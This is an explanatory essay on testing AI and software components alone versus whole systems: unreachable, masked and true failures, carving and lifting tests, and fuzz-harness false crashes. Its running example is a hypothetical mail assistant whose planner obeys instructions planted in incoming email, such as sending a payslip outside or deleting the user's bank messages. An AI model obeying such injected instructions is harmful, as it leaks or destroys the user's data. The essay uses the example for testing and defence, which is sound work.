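# Component-Level Failures in AI Systems: When They Are False Alarms and How to Trace Them to Real Inputs

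## Testing a part alone and testing the whole system

Component-level testing runs one part of a system by itself, on inputs the tester gives it directly. Its most familiar form is the unit test, where the part is a single function of a program. System-level, or end-to-end, testing gives inputs to the whole system from outside and judges what it does. Bender (2016) explains in *Testing on the Toilet*, Google's series of short lessons for programmers, that an end-to-end test treats everything between input and output as a black box. Builders of AI systems do both kinds of testing. They score a driving network on stored images, which *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls model-level testing and compares to unit testing, and they also test the network while it drives. They attack a language model with prompts they write themselves, and they also attack the product built around it.

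Testing a part alone and testing the whole system can give different results. A part may fail on an input that the rest of the system would never give it, or make an error that the rest of the system corrects. Such failures are false alarms. Investigating them wastes time, but dismissing a real failure as a false alarm is worse. Software engineers can partly address this problem with carving, which extracts tests of one function from a recorded run of the whole program, and lifting, which turns a failing function input back into a program input and runs the whole program again. It is less clear how well these methods work for language models, perception networks and computer-use agents, because testers often cannot record the inputs of these components, trace them back to system inputs or list them.

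### A mail assistant

Consider a hypothetical assistant that handles a person's office email. Its design resembles that of real products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which, according to Microsoft, gathers content the user has permission to see, sends a prompt to a language model, then checks the response and generates commands from it. The hypothetical assistant has four parts. A search tool finds messages relevant to the user's request and returns the first 2,000 characters of each. A planning model, or planner, is a language model that reads the request and the search results and writes a plan, such as sending an itinerary to a colleague. A tool-calling step, which is ordinary code, turns the plan into commands for the mail server. An output filter blocks outgoing messages that contain payroll or bank data and are addressed to someone outside the company.

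A tester wants to know whether text inside a message can hijack the planner. She bypasses the mailbox and writes a search result herself, in the search tool's format. It contains a made-up message with an instruction addressed to the assistant. She gives the result to the planner along with a harmless request, and the planner copies the instruction into its plan.

This is isolated red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures of one component by feeding it inputs directly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses the corresponding term micro-level red teaming, which concentrates on the model. The paper's macro-level red teaming covers the system's whole life from inception to retirement, so it is much broader than running the finished system end to end. Whether the tester has found a fault in the assistant depends on the three parts she left out.

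### Failures of a part and failures of the whole

A component is any part of a system that someone can run alone. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats each component as a system made of further components, down to the level where any further structure can't be seen or doesn't matter. The planner is a component of the assistant, and the assistant is a component of the company's computer systems, so a tester has to decide first where the boundary is. If the boundary is around the assistant, the system inputs are everything that enters from outside, including the user's request and every message a stranger sends to the mailbox. The search tool is upstream of the planner because it produces the planner's input. The tool-calling step and the filter are downstream because they act on the planner's output.

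A component-level failure is an output that breaks the component's own requirement when the component runs alone. A system-level failure is behaviour of the whole system that breaks a requirement on the whole system. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as only a fault in the larger system, meaning a possible cause of a system-level failure. They give two reasons why a fault may never lead to one. The first is redundancy, which may be deliberate, as with the output filter, or accidental. The second is that the system may never use the part of its state that is wrong, or may overwrite it before using it. For example, if the planner writes the wrong date into a field that the tool-calling step ignores, the error has no effect on what the system does.

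An oracle is the rule testers use to decide what counts as a failure. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that recognises leap years. The function returns "false" for 1900, and checking that answer requires some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. The oracle for the planner might be that a plan contains no action the user didn't ask for, while the oracle for the assistant might be that no mail is sent or deleted against the user's wishes.

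*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that it is unreasonable to assume a single true oracle for each piece of software, because one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. For example, one employee may want the assistant to act on requests in colleagues' messages, while another would regard that as a hijacking. An oracle can also be wrong, so *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) proposes testing a benchmark's oracle on cases with a known answer, such as a run in which the agent accomplishes nothing. In the tester's experiment with the invented search result, there is no user, so she can't apply the assistant's oracle, which depends on what the user wanted. She can apply only the planner's oracle until she supplies a whole system input.

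### Unreachable, masked and true alarms

A little notation makes the cases exact. Let *s* be a system input, here the user's request together with the contents of the mailbox. The upstream parts act as a map *g* that turns *s* into the component input *u*, so that *u* = *g*(*s*). In the assistant, *g* is the search tool plus the code that puts the request and the results into one prompt. The component is *f*, the planner, and everything downstream of it is *h*. The behaviour of the whole system is then

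*h*(*f*(*g*(*s*))).

The tester who works on the planner alone picks *u* as she likes and looks at *f*(*u*). She runs neither *g* nor *h*.

Now let *D* be the set of deployed inputs, the system inputs that matter in use. A component input *u* is reachable if some *s* in *D* gives *g*(*s*) = *u*. For a *u* on which the component fails, there are three possibilities:

- The failure is unreachable if no *s* in *D* gives *u*.
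- The failure is masked if some *s* in *D* gives *u*, but for every such *s* the behaviour *h*(*f*(*u*)) meets the requirements on the system.
- The failure is a true alarm if, for at least one *s* in *D* that gives *u*, the behaviour *h*(*f*(*u*)) breaks a requirement on the system.

Unreachable and masked failures are both false alarms. The definitions mention every *s* that gives *u* because upstream parts discard information. For example, two mailboxes might produce the same prompt even though one has an extra line, past the 2,000th character, in which a customer cancels the order that the planner is about to confirm. The assistant does the same thing in both cases, which is wrong when the customer has cancelled.

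The chain is a simplification. A language model can give different outputs for the same *u*, so for a planner, "fails" has to mean "fails often enough to matter". Many systems also run in a closed loop, where the component's output changes its next input.

Three invented search results all mislead the planner when it runs alone, but their outcomes differ when the whole system is tested. For now, let *D* contain every request the user might type and every set of mailbox contents that anyone could produce by sending mail.

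The first is a single message of 30,000 characters with the instruction at the very end, and the planner obeys only after reading all the filler. The search tool cuts messages at 2,000 characters, so nobody can put this text in front of the planner by mailing it. The failure is unreachable. (Fifteen messages of 2,000 characters might do the same work, but that would be a different *u*, and the tester would have to try it separately.)

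Another result is a three-line email telling the assistant to send the user's latest payslip to an outside address. Any stranger could send this email. The planner follows the instruction, the tool-calling step issues the command, and the filter blocks the outgoing message. This failure is masked if the assistant still does what the user asked for.

The last result, just as short, contains an instruction for the assistant to delete every message from the user's bank. The filter checks only outgoing mail, so it doesn't stop the deletion. The alarm is true because the user loses the messages.

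Software testers use a similar chain for a defective line of code. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) gives Ammann and Offutt's textbook version: a test must reach the line, the line must corrupt the program's state, the corruption must spread to the final state, and the tester must be able to observe it there. In the payslip case, the corruption doesn't spread to the final state. In the 30,000-character case, the chain breaks earlier, because the planner runs on every request but never receives the input that makes it fail.

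### Two meanings of "false alarm"

In unit testing, the term "false alarm" concerns the inputs a component receives. Kampmann and Zeller (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Unit Test Generation and System Test Generation*, use it when a test generator calls a function with inputs that would not occur in the system. Gross, Fraser and Zeller (2012), in *Search-Based System Testing*, also call these "false failures", since the generated test is at fault, not the program.

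Research on automated driving is at least as concerned with how a component's error affects the rest of the system. The error may be real, but an alarm is unwarranted if the error has no effect on the driving. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer et al., 2023) gives the example of a car whose perception system misses another vehicle. The miss is dangerous if the planned path is likely to run into that vehicle. If the path leads elsewhere, even an egregious miss carries little risk, and a car that fell back on a safety manoeuvre after every miss would be hard to tolerate. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer et al., 2022) makes the same distinction for predictions. In its example, a car predicted to stay in its lane turns either towards the automated vehicle or away from it. The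 prediction is wrong in both cases, but only the turn towards the vehicle calls for an alarm.

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving systems, describes one "semantic gap" between what an attacker can do in the world, such as putting a sticker on a sign, and the pixel changes that fool a network, and another between the network's error and an effect on the vehicle. These correspond to *g* and *h*. The meaning of "false alarm" varies in the driving literature. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), it is an object that the perception system reports but that isn't there. This is a component-level failure and may well cause a crash. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), it is a monitor's warning during normal driving.

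The two claims need different evidence. "Unreachable" is a claim about every *s* in *D*, and the evidence for it concerns *g*. The 2,000-character cut is strong evidence because it excludes the long message whatever anyone sends. A search that finds no suitable *s* is much weaker evidence. "Masked" is a claim about what happens after the failure. To support it, someone has to pass *f*(*u*) through *h* and apply the system's oracle in more than one situation, since the same missed vehicle can be harmless on one path and fatal on another. Different changes to the system can also make each claim false. The long message becomes reachable if an engineer raises the search tool's limit to 40,000 characters, and the payslip goes out if an administrator exempts an address from the filter.

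Much the same distinction arises in ordinary software security. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the reasons a supplier may give for declaring a product unaffected by a known flaw in one of its components. The product may never execute the flawed code. For example, applications that used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers were not vulnerable to its Heartbleed bug. Alternatively, an attacker may be unable to control what reaches the code, or a built-in protection may block the attack. CISA counts cleaning input further upstream as a built-in protection, whereas in the notation above it belongs to *g* and makes the failure unreachable. CISA also treats all such statements as assertions by the supplier, which the customer may accept or reject.

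### Which inputs count as deployed

All of these verdicts depend on *D*, and people mean at least three things by it.

*D* can be the recorded inputs, those in the logs of past use. Such logs often exist, and Microsoft, for instance, logs interactions with Copilot Chat for auditing. *D* can also be the permitted inputs, those that the system accepts or that its makers' specification covers. In driving, this specification is called the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system will be deployed. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes current testing as starting from this domain. Finally, *D* can be the inputs that an attacker could supply.

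Whether the deleted bank messages are a false alarm depends on the choice of *D*, even though the assistant stays the same. If the company has six months of logs in which nobody mailed the assistant an instruction, and *D* is the recorded inputs, then no *s* gives the tester's *u*. The failure is unreachable, so the alarm is false. The alarm is true if *D* is what an attacker could supply, because one message from a stranger is enough to cause the failure. It is also true under the permitted reading, because the mail server accepts any well-formed message.

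None of the three sets of inputs has to contain the others. An attacker who paints over a road sign may create an input outside the operational design domain. Conversely, a planner failure that needs an oddly worded user request may be reachable through permitted inputs. A stranger who can only write to the mailbox couldn't trigger it, because they can't type the user's request.

Recorded inputs are the natural choice for measuring how often the assistant goes wrong in ordinary use, if the logs are long enough and use hasn't changed. They are a poor choice for a security question, because the logs can't include an attack that hasn't happened yet. But it is easy to claim that an attacker could supply almost any input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) therefore asks researchers who study an attack in a security context for at least one sufficiently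 motivating example, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) asks red teams to write down a threat model, as specific as they can make it, and keep to it. The mail assistant's threat model could be one line stating that the attacker can send mail to the user and do nothing else.

### Why test a part alone

Kampmann and Zeller point out that a failure found at the system level is a true alarm from the start, because a user or a third party could have supplied the input. But Bender describes end-to-end tests as slower and flakier than unit tests, and says they take more work to maintain. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) names scalability as the major advantage of testing components. The tester with her invented search results, for example, can try thousands of them without filling a mailbox or waiting for a mail server.

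She can also examine the inside of the component. If it is a function, she can use computationally demanding methods such as symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead the program down a chosen path. These methods can handle a small unit, but seldom a whole stack of web server, database and operating system. If the component is a language model and she has its weights, she can compute which changes to the prompt move the output towards the one she wants. If she tested the assistant from outside, she would see only whether it sent a message.

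The remaining reason to test a part alone is to find out which component caused a failure. End-to-end tests are difficult to debug (Google Testing Blog, 2020). *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) finds it very common for errors in many different components of a driving system to produce exactly the same violation. If the bank's messages disappear from the mailbox, the planner may have followed a stranger's instructions, the search tool may have returned the wrong messages, or the tool-calling step may have mixed up two message numbers. Running the planner alone on the prompt it received shows whether the planner gave the order to delete them.

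## Carving tests from recorded runs and lifting their failures

People who write unit tests by hand usually know roughly what the function is for, but test generators work without that knowledge and can produce false alarms faster than anyone can read them. In *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior*, Gross, Fraser and Zeller ran Randoop, a tool that strings together random method calls, for 15 minutes on each of five open-source Java programs: an address book, a calculator, and small programs for presentations, spreadsheets and word processing. Randoop reported 181 failures, all of them false alarms.

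They reached this verdict by hand, working out the issue behind each failure and asking whether any user input could trigger it. This took three to four minutes per failure. The 181 failures came from 25 issues. Four of these were misuses of Java's runtime library, such as calling its methods in the wrong order, and the rest were misuses of the programs' own classes.

All 112 failures in the address book had the same cause. Randoop's test was 88 calls long, and the researchers shrank it to five lines. It creates two address books, then creates a category in one of them under a category that belongs to the other. The code can't handle this, but the application only ever creates one address book, and the upstream code has no way to make a second. This is good evidence that the failure is unreachable if *D*, the set of deployed inputs, is everything a user can do through the interface. The other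 verdicts also depend on a few minutes' reading per failure, so a mistake or two wouldn't be surprising, though it would hardly affect the overall result.

Gross and colleagues found six real bugs in the programs by testing them through their graphical interfaces. The calculator, for instance, fails on "500 * 2 + 1 =" because it displays the intermediate result as "1,000" and then can't parse the comma. They write that Randoop could have found such bugs too, but only among thousands of false failures.

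### Crashes from machine-written harnesses

That study is more than a decade old, but language models have made the problem current again. Fuzzing means running software on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A library, such as one that encodes video, can't run by itself, so someone has to write a harness, a small program that calls the library's functions with arguments built from the fuzzer's random bytes. Language models can now write harnesses in bulk, and many of those harnesses misuse the library.

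In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a harness for the video library libaom that picks one of two image formats at random but always allocates memory for the smaller one. When it picks the larger format, the encoder reads past the end of the buffer and crashes several layers deep in library code. The crash report appears to show a bounds error in the encoder.

The researchers compared four harness generators on 20 C and C++ libraries. After each tool had removed duplicate crashes and discarded those it attributed to its own harness, they checked the rest by hand.

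| Harness generator | Crashes reported as library bugs | Genuine | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

Lyu and colleagues built FuzzAgent and also judged its rivals' crashes, so the comparison isn't neutral. But maintainers of the libraries have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs, which independently supports the last row. FuzzAgent does better partly because it inspects the values in memory at the time of the crash. In 239 of PromeFuzz's 315 false reports, the mistake depended on values that neither the harness's code nor the crash trace showed. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) manually checked crashes from several generators and also attributed them to flawed harnesses.

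Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen has an even harder task because it targets functions deep inside a program that existing tests seldom reach, and these functions often rely on their callers to check the data first. It writes harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 1,555 functions and got 5,080 crashes. The tool's own language-model agent, which decides whether the program or the harness is at fault, labelled about 70% of them false.

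They then tried two remedies. Telling the harness writer in advance what each function requires of its inputs reduced the number of crashes by only 2% to 8%. The more effective remedy was a second agent that read the code of the function's callers and checked whether the crash could happen when the program starts from a normal entry point. It dismissed between 57% and 65% of the crashes that the first agent had blamed on the program. One of these was in GetRoot, a function that reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has two bytes. The harness gave it one byte. In the real program, the caller first rejects anything shorter than three bytes, so the program never triggers this flaw.

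Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of the second agent's analyses and found only ten reliable. The agent also contradicted itself when they ran it again on the same crash, and sometimes the disagreement was about *D*. In one run, it called a crash feasible because three public functions could trigger it, while in another it called the crash infeasible because the project itself always uses those functions correctly. The two answers differ on whose calls count, which reading the code more carefully won't settle.

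False reports also burden the people who receive them. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, wrote to the maintainers of 50 projects about machine-written harnesses. Most never replied, and those who did worried mainly about trust, because earlier tools had sent them convincing reports of crashes that the harness itself had caused. One of the paper's rules for a correct harness is that any crash it causes must also be reproducible, at the same place in the code, by a harness that properly uses only the library's public functions. This rule requires reachability, with *D* set to whatever a well-behaved caller may do. Inspecting the source code cannot settle reachability in general, so their system checks a weaker condition, that a chain of calls leads from a public function to the code in question. Of the 42 bugs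 they reported with this system, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two.

Running the real program gives better evidence than any of these checks. Lyu and colleagues could trigger seven of their 21 libaom bugs without a harness, by giving crafted files or arguments to the command-line tools that ship with the library. The other 14 may still affect other programs that use the library. Amusuo and colleagues recommend confirming crashes this way in future work, by building the complete program and generating an input at its entry point that triggers the crash. That input may be hard to find from a crash deep inside the program. Carving and lifting make the search easier because they start from a run of the whole program, so at least one system input that reaches the function is already known.

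### Recording a call and replaying it

Carving was originally meant to reduce the resources needed to repeat system tests. In *Carving Differential Unit Test Cases from System Test Cases* (2006), Elbaum, Chin and colleagues proposed extracting the part of a system test that concerns one method and rerunning only that part. While the system test runs, their tool saves the program's state just before the method starts and just after it ends. These two states make up the carved test. When a programmer later changes the method, the tool loads the earlier state, runs the new version, and compares the result with the later state.

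This procedure doesn't need anyone to write down what the method should do, because the old version's behaviour serves as the oracle. But a difference shows only that the behaviour has changed, and the programmer may have intended the change.

Saving everything in memory is impractical because a Java program can hold hundreds of thousands of live objects. The tool saves only the objects that the method could reach from its parameters or, in a version that saves less, only those within a fixed number of steps from the parameters. With a limit of one step, most of the carved tests couldn't finish because the method needed data that the tool hadn't saved.

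Elbaum and colleagues tried this on Siena, a Java system that passes event notifications between programs. Siena came with 567 system tests and several versions in which other researchers had planted faults. Carving tests for all its methods took about two hours. Replaying the carved tests for the changed methods then took an average of 19 minutes per version, compared with 135 minutes for the full set of system tests. Together, the carved tests detected every fault that the system tests detected.

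The match between individual tests was looser. For one planted fault, only 24% of the passing system tests had carved tests that all passed too. In the other 76%, a method left a different state behind but the program's output stayed correct. Elbaum and colleagues suggest that either the fault never spread to the output or the code change was harmless. The first seems more likely, because only the faulty methods showed any differences in this version. If so, these were masked failures. Carved tests also missed some system test failures. For another fault, 18 of the 203 failing system tests had no failing carved test, because the method hadn't run in the original recording and tests can be carved only from recorded calls.

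Elbaum and colleagues also suggest that a difference in a carved test could trigger the full system test it came from, to see whether the difference shows up in the program's output. This is a simple form of lifting because the carved test uses the exact recorded values, so the tester already has the system input that produces them.

### Letting the recorded values vary

A test that repeats old values can't discover that the function fails on new ones. Kampmann and Zeller (2018), in *Carving Parameterized Unit Tests*, therefore let some of the recorded values change, and in 2019 they generalised the method so that it could join any generator of system tests to any generator of unit tests. It has five steps:

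1. **Carve.** Run the whole program on some system input, and record a function call together with its context.
2. **Map.** Look for values in the context that also occur in the system input, and note where they occur.
3. **Free.** Turn the matched values into parameters of the carved test, and keep everything else as recorded.
4. **Test.** Let a unit test generator choose new values for the parameters until the function fails or runs code that no earlier test had run.
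5. **Lift.** Put the new values into the system input in place of the old ones, and run the whole program. Report the result only if it recurs.

Kampmann and Zeller define the context as the value of every global variable, and of every local variable in the function, when the recorded stretch of execution begins. It leaves out the variables of other functions that haven't finished, and it doesn't fully capture things outside the program, such as open files. Their tool also stops recording a data structure that gets too large. They accept these gaps because a failure caused by an incomplete context shouldn't recur when the whole program runs.

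A mapping is a rule for turning a context back into a system input. It is meant to undo *g*, the work of the upstream code. Kampmann and Zeller call a mapping reversible for a new context if running the program on the resulting system input reaches the same function in that same context. They require a mapping to be reversible only for some contexts, preferably many.

A variable is reversible if the tester can change it at the function and still get the changed context from a real system input. Formally, the variable must have a new value in at least one context for which the mapping is reversible. Since one such context is enough, a reversible variable may still have many values that no system input can produce.

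Finding out exactly which variables are reversible would require solving for every condition the program checks on the way to the function. Kampmann and Zeller guess instead. Their prototype frees a variable if its recorded value appears as text inside a system input, with whole numbers written in decimal. This comparison is quick but can be wrong. If the system input is "1 + 2", any variable that holds a 1 will match, whatever its purpose. A bad guess wastes time but doesn't lead to a false report, because the last step runs the whole program.

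### A calculator and a login

The 2018 paper explains the method with bc, a command-line calculator. When a user types "1 + 2", the program converts each number to its internal format and calls the function bc_add with the two numbers, a place to store the result, and a 0 for the minimum number of decimal places. The tool records this call. Because 1 and 2 appear in the text the user typed, the tool makes them parameters and keeps the 0 fixed. The carved test accepts any two whole numbers, so a generator can try pairs such as 337747944 and 352295539 without restarting the calculator each time.

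Suppose the carved test fails on 10 and 20. The tool has a record that the first parameter came from the "1" in the input and the second from the "2", so it writes "10 + 20" and runs the whole calculator on that. If the calculator fails, the tool reports the failure along with the input, which anyone can type to reproduce it. If the calculator gives 30, the tool reports nothing.

The 2019 example crosses more layers. A login page built with Django, a web framework written in Python, looks up users in SQLite, a database written in C. Radamsa, a random generator of system tests, tries the user name "d7wfv" and the password "xczZ7tz". Before looking up the user, the program calls a C function that inserts a value into a prepared query. One of the function's five arguments is SQLite's internal representation of the query. A unit test generator would have almost no chance of inventing a valid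 one, but the carved test gets it from the recording.

Another argument, the text "d7wfv", is identical to the user name in the login request, so the tool lets it vary. Kampmann and Zeller then run KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, on the carved test to find values of this text that would take the C code down new paths. KLEE can't run on the whole system because it can't handle web requests or Python. It generates two new user names, "admin" and "q", which both make the carved test run new code.

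The last step is to log in with each user name. With "q", the system behaves as it did before, so the tool discards that name. Because "admin" is a real user's name, the system goes on to check the password, which it had never done in the earlier runs. KLEE found this name because the recorded context contained the whole database. In this example the tool was looking for new code to run, and neither name exposes a bug, but a failure would go through the same steps.

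Kampmann and Zeller don't explain why "q" failed to lift. One possible reason is that the carved test keeps the recorded text length of 6, which is correct for "d7wfv" and "admin" (five characters plus an end marker) but wrong for "q". The full system would have calculated a new length.

The method can't do the same with the password. Django adds random characters to it and hashes it before storing it in the database, so the recorded value looks nothing like "xczZ7tz". The text comparison finds no match, and the password stays fixed in the carved test. Even a comparison that identified the variable holding the hashed password wouldn't help, because the tool would have to reverse the hash to recover the text to type into the login form, which cryptographic hashes are designed to make infeasible.

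### What the 2019 evaluation measured

Kampmann and Zeller evaluated the method on six command-line C programs: the checksum tool b2sum; the text tools paste, tac, cut and sed; and dc, another calculator. They built two prototypes. Basilisk tests the carved functions with KLEE, and Fuzzilisk tests them with a simple fuzzer that tries random and extreme values. Each prototype ran five times on each program, for 15 minutes each time. In the table below, the speed-ups come from Fuzzilisk and the other columns from Basilisk.

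| Program | Mean speed-up of a unit test over a system test | Functions tested | Tests lifted per run | Lifted tests that raised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b2sum | 1,165 times | 17 of 204 | 876 | 3.9% |
| paste | 1,196 times | 21 of 152 | 758 | 3.6% |
| tac | 1,393 times | 18 of 177 | 871 | 2.2% |
| dc | 5,005 times | 1 of 154 | 267 | 0.0% |
| cut | 281 times | 37 of 205 | 393 | 2.5% |
| sed | 1,685 times | 38 of 290 | 670 | 12.4% |

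Overall, they report that a unit test ran 495 times faster than a system test. This is lower than the figure for five of the six programs, so it can't be a simple average of them. The Django login test ran only about 46 times faster, taking 37 milliseconds per attempt instead of 1.7 seconds, because the carved test still had to run a database query. The average reported for the 2018 version of the method was only 30 times. The gain clearly depends heavily on the program and the set-up, but even a 30-fold gain would let a tester try many more values in the same time.

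The speed did improve results for the whole system, at least on five of the programs, where Basilisk's system tests covered between 5% and 59% more of the program's branches than Radamsa's did in the same 15 minutes. Basilisk started out behind because carving takes time, but it typically overtook Radamsa after about eight minutes.

Of the tests that Basilisk lifted, 4.53% were "effective", which Kampmann and Zeller define as making the whole program run code that no earlier test had run. The evaluation therefore shows that new values found in a carved function can make the whole program run new code. It doesn't show how many of the failures found in carved functions are true alarms, because none of the paper's tables counts confirmed bugs.

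The results were also uneven across the programs, which the average doesn't show. The percentages in the table imply about 174 effective tests across the six programs in an average set of runs, and about 83 of these came from sed. Many of the new sed tests contained "q", a command that makes sed quit, which KLEE had found and Radamsa never did. Without sed, the share of effective tests falls to just under 3%. The large majority of tests weren't effective, but lifting can fail even when the function's behaviour is reachable, so these results are unconfirmed, not disproved.

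The figure for random testing needs even more care. Kampmann and Zeller write that under 0.001% of the random calls that raise coverage or cause a failure in the carved function do so again after lifting. This doesn't match their own table, where the denominator is every unit test that the fuzzer executed, around 3.75 million per run on average. Nearly all of those tests had found nothing worth lifting. According to the table, Fuzzilisk lifted 0.0012% of its unit tests, and 0.0003% were effective. Dividing the second number by the first gives a success rate of roughly a quarter among the tests that it lifted. (With such heavily rounded numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 30%.)

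On a like-for-like basis, lifting worked more often for random testing than for KLEE, at about 25% against 4.53%, so Fuzzilisk's tiny percentage isn't evidence that failures found by random testing almost never lift. Random testing still isn't the better choice, because Basilisk lifted 639 tests per run and got around 29 effective ones, while Fuzzilisk lifted only about 46 and got around 11. Basilisk's final coverage was also at least as high on every program.

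The calculator dc had the largest speed-up and the worst results. It stores numbers as strings of bytes that don't look like the digits the user typed, so the text comparison has almost nothing to match. Basilisk found only one function it could test with new values, and none of the values it lifted raised coverage. Basilisk covered 19% of dc's branches, while Radamsa alone covered 36%. The calculator bc has a similar difficulty, which Kampmann and Zeller got around in 2018 by writing 76 lines of code for bc's number format. Each program that stores its data in an unusual way would need its own code like this.

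*Reactive Bottom-Up Testing* (2025) works backwards from a failure without relying on matching text. Its prototype, Griller, fuzzes a function alone, then uses symbolic execution to work out the conditions under which it crashed. It follows the chain of callers back from the function and filters out crashes whose conditions those callers can't satisfy. This can handle values that the program has transformed along the way if the tool can solve the resulting conditions, but it too would fail on a hashed password.

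### Replaying only observed values at Meta

Meta uses carving on a much larger scale but leaves out the search for new values. *Observation-based unit test generation at Meta* (Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen, which the company first built for the Instagram app on Android. TestGen adds recording code to the app. When a person or an automatic test runs the app, this code saves the arguments of chosen functions, the objects the functions belong to, and the values they return. From each recording, TestGen can generate a unit test that calls the function again with the same object and arguments and checks that it returns the same value. These tests run automatically whenever an engineer proposes a change to the code they cover.

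Alshahwan and colleagues argue that the tests avoid false positives because every input comes from a real run. This is mostly right about reachability, since the recorded inputs did occur in the app, whereas Randoop's second address book never could. But saving a single large object in full could take hours, so TestGen saves nested objects only to a certain depth and leaves anything deeper empty. The object in the test may therefore differ from the one in the app. The input also comes from the old version of the app, and if engineers have since changed the upstream code, the new version may never produce it.

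A failing test doesn't always indicate a bug, even when its inputs are realistic. TestGen, like Elbaum's carved tests, uses the old behaviour as the oracle, so an intended change will also make a test fail. Engineers can then update the expected value, regenerate the test or delete it with one click.

Between July and December 2023, Meta ran 518 of these tests a total of 9,617,349 times. They failed 75,722 times and blocked 5,702 proposed code changes. The paper's abstract calls these 5,702 "faults", but its results section notes that engineers often submit unfinished changes just to see what the tests will catch, and that other tests may have flagged the same changes. A better indication of TestGen's value is that its tests would have caught 13 of 16 past problems that were serious enough to delay a release of the app.

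TestGen can't find a failure on an input that nobody has recorded. If every recorded run of the Instagram app used short user names, the tests will pass even if a function breaks on a very long one. Kampmann and Zeller's method could try the long name, but it would then have to show that the whole app accepts it.

Both methods assume that a function gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state. TestGen enforces this by running each new test five times and discarding any that don't pass consistently. A language model may give different results from the same state. Amusuo and colleagues built a replay tool that extracts their crash-checking agent's inputs from logged prompts, so they can run the agent without the rest of the system. When they replayed 200 crashes three times each, the agent reached the same verdict all three times on only 137.

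## What it shows when a failure does not lift

A failed lift shows only that one system input did not reproduce the component-level failure on one run. That isn't enough to call the failure unreachable or masked, since both are claims about every relevant input in *D*. A successful lift, by contrast, gives the tester a system input that makes the whole system fail, so the component-level failure is a true alarm if that input belongs to *D*.

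Kampmann and Zeller call a function's failure a false positive if it doesn't recur when the whole system runs. They are right in the sense that the tool wrongly predicted a failure for a particular system input. But the function may still fail in the same way on another system input, or on the same one in a later run.

### Why a lift fails

Suppose the tester of the mail assistant finds that the planner, run alone, obeys a message telling it to delete all mail from the user's bank. She sends that message to a test mailbox and types a harmless request to the assistant, but the bank's mail is not deleted. Kampmann and Zeller give three reasons why a lift can fail, and all of them could apply here.

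One explanation is that the mapping isn't reversible for the new value, so the lifted system input doesn't produce the component input she tested. Perhaps the search tool left her message out of the results. A differently worded email might still put the same text in front of the planner, so the failure may well be reachable. With the calculator dc, the prototypes could hardly match its stored numbers to the digits in its input, yet a user can put almost any number into dc by typing it, so this kind of failed lift can mean very little. In the hashed password example, if a database function fails on one particular hash, some password very probably produces that hash, so the failure is reachable if *D* is everything the login form permits. But nobody could find that password, so the failure isn't reachable if *D* is what an attacker could supply.

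Another reason a failure may not lift is that the test's context is incomplete. Kampmann and Zeller give the example of a file that the real program would have opened but the carved test didn't. The function then runs error-handling code that it wouldn't run in the full system. The test caused this failure, but the file might also be unavailable in a real run if the disk is full or someone has deleted it. For the mail assistant, the test might lack an earlier turn of the conversation or a detail that a simulated tool left out.

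The remaining reason a failure may not lift is nondeterminism. Kampmann and Zeller assume that the program's behaviour depends only on its inputs. If the planner obeys the message on one run in twenty, the tester may have sent an email that can trigger the failure and been unlucky.

From outside, these cases look the same. The tester can learn more by recording the value that arrives at the component during the lifted run. Kampmann and Zeller distinguish four outcomes for a variable that she has changed:

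| Value in the lifted run | Likely explanation | Could the failure still be reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the run never gets to the component | An earlier decision in the program depends on the changed input | Yes, unless that decision stops every failing value |
| The new value | The variable holds a piece of the system input | Yes, because the value itself can get there |
| The old value | The variable holds a constant from the source code that happened to match the input | Not by changing this piece of input, but perhaps through another caller |
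| Some other value | The program calculates the variable | Yes, if some other input gives the value she wants |

If the new value arrives and nothing goes wrong, the tester should look at the rest of the context. The user name "q" may have been such a case, where the name arrived unchanged but the full system recalculated its length. If every part of the component input matches and the component is deterministic, the component must have failed again and something downstream masked the failure for this system input, though perhaps not for others.

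Calculated values are often easy to deal with. Suppose a function receives amounts in cents and fails on 20. If the tester types "20", the program converts it to 2,000 before calling the function, so she should type "0.20" instead. She can use the failed lift to work out how to correct the mapping.

A lifted input can also run different new code from what the tester predicted. Kampmann and Zeller saw this several times, though they expect it to be less common when the goal is to find bugs. If the whole system fails in a different way from the component, the tester has a genuine failure to report but still doesn't know whether the original one is real.

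### Proving that no input reaches the failure

Showing that a failure is unreachable requires accounting for every output the upstream code could produce. A proof about the code can do this, but running the system more often doesn't.

Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023), in *Outcome Logic*, compare two kinds of proof about a program *C*. Both relate a condition *P* on the state before *C* runs to a condition *Q* on the state afterwards:

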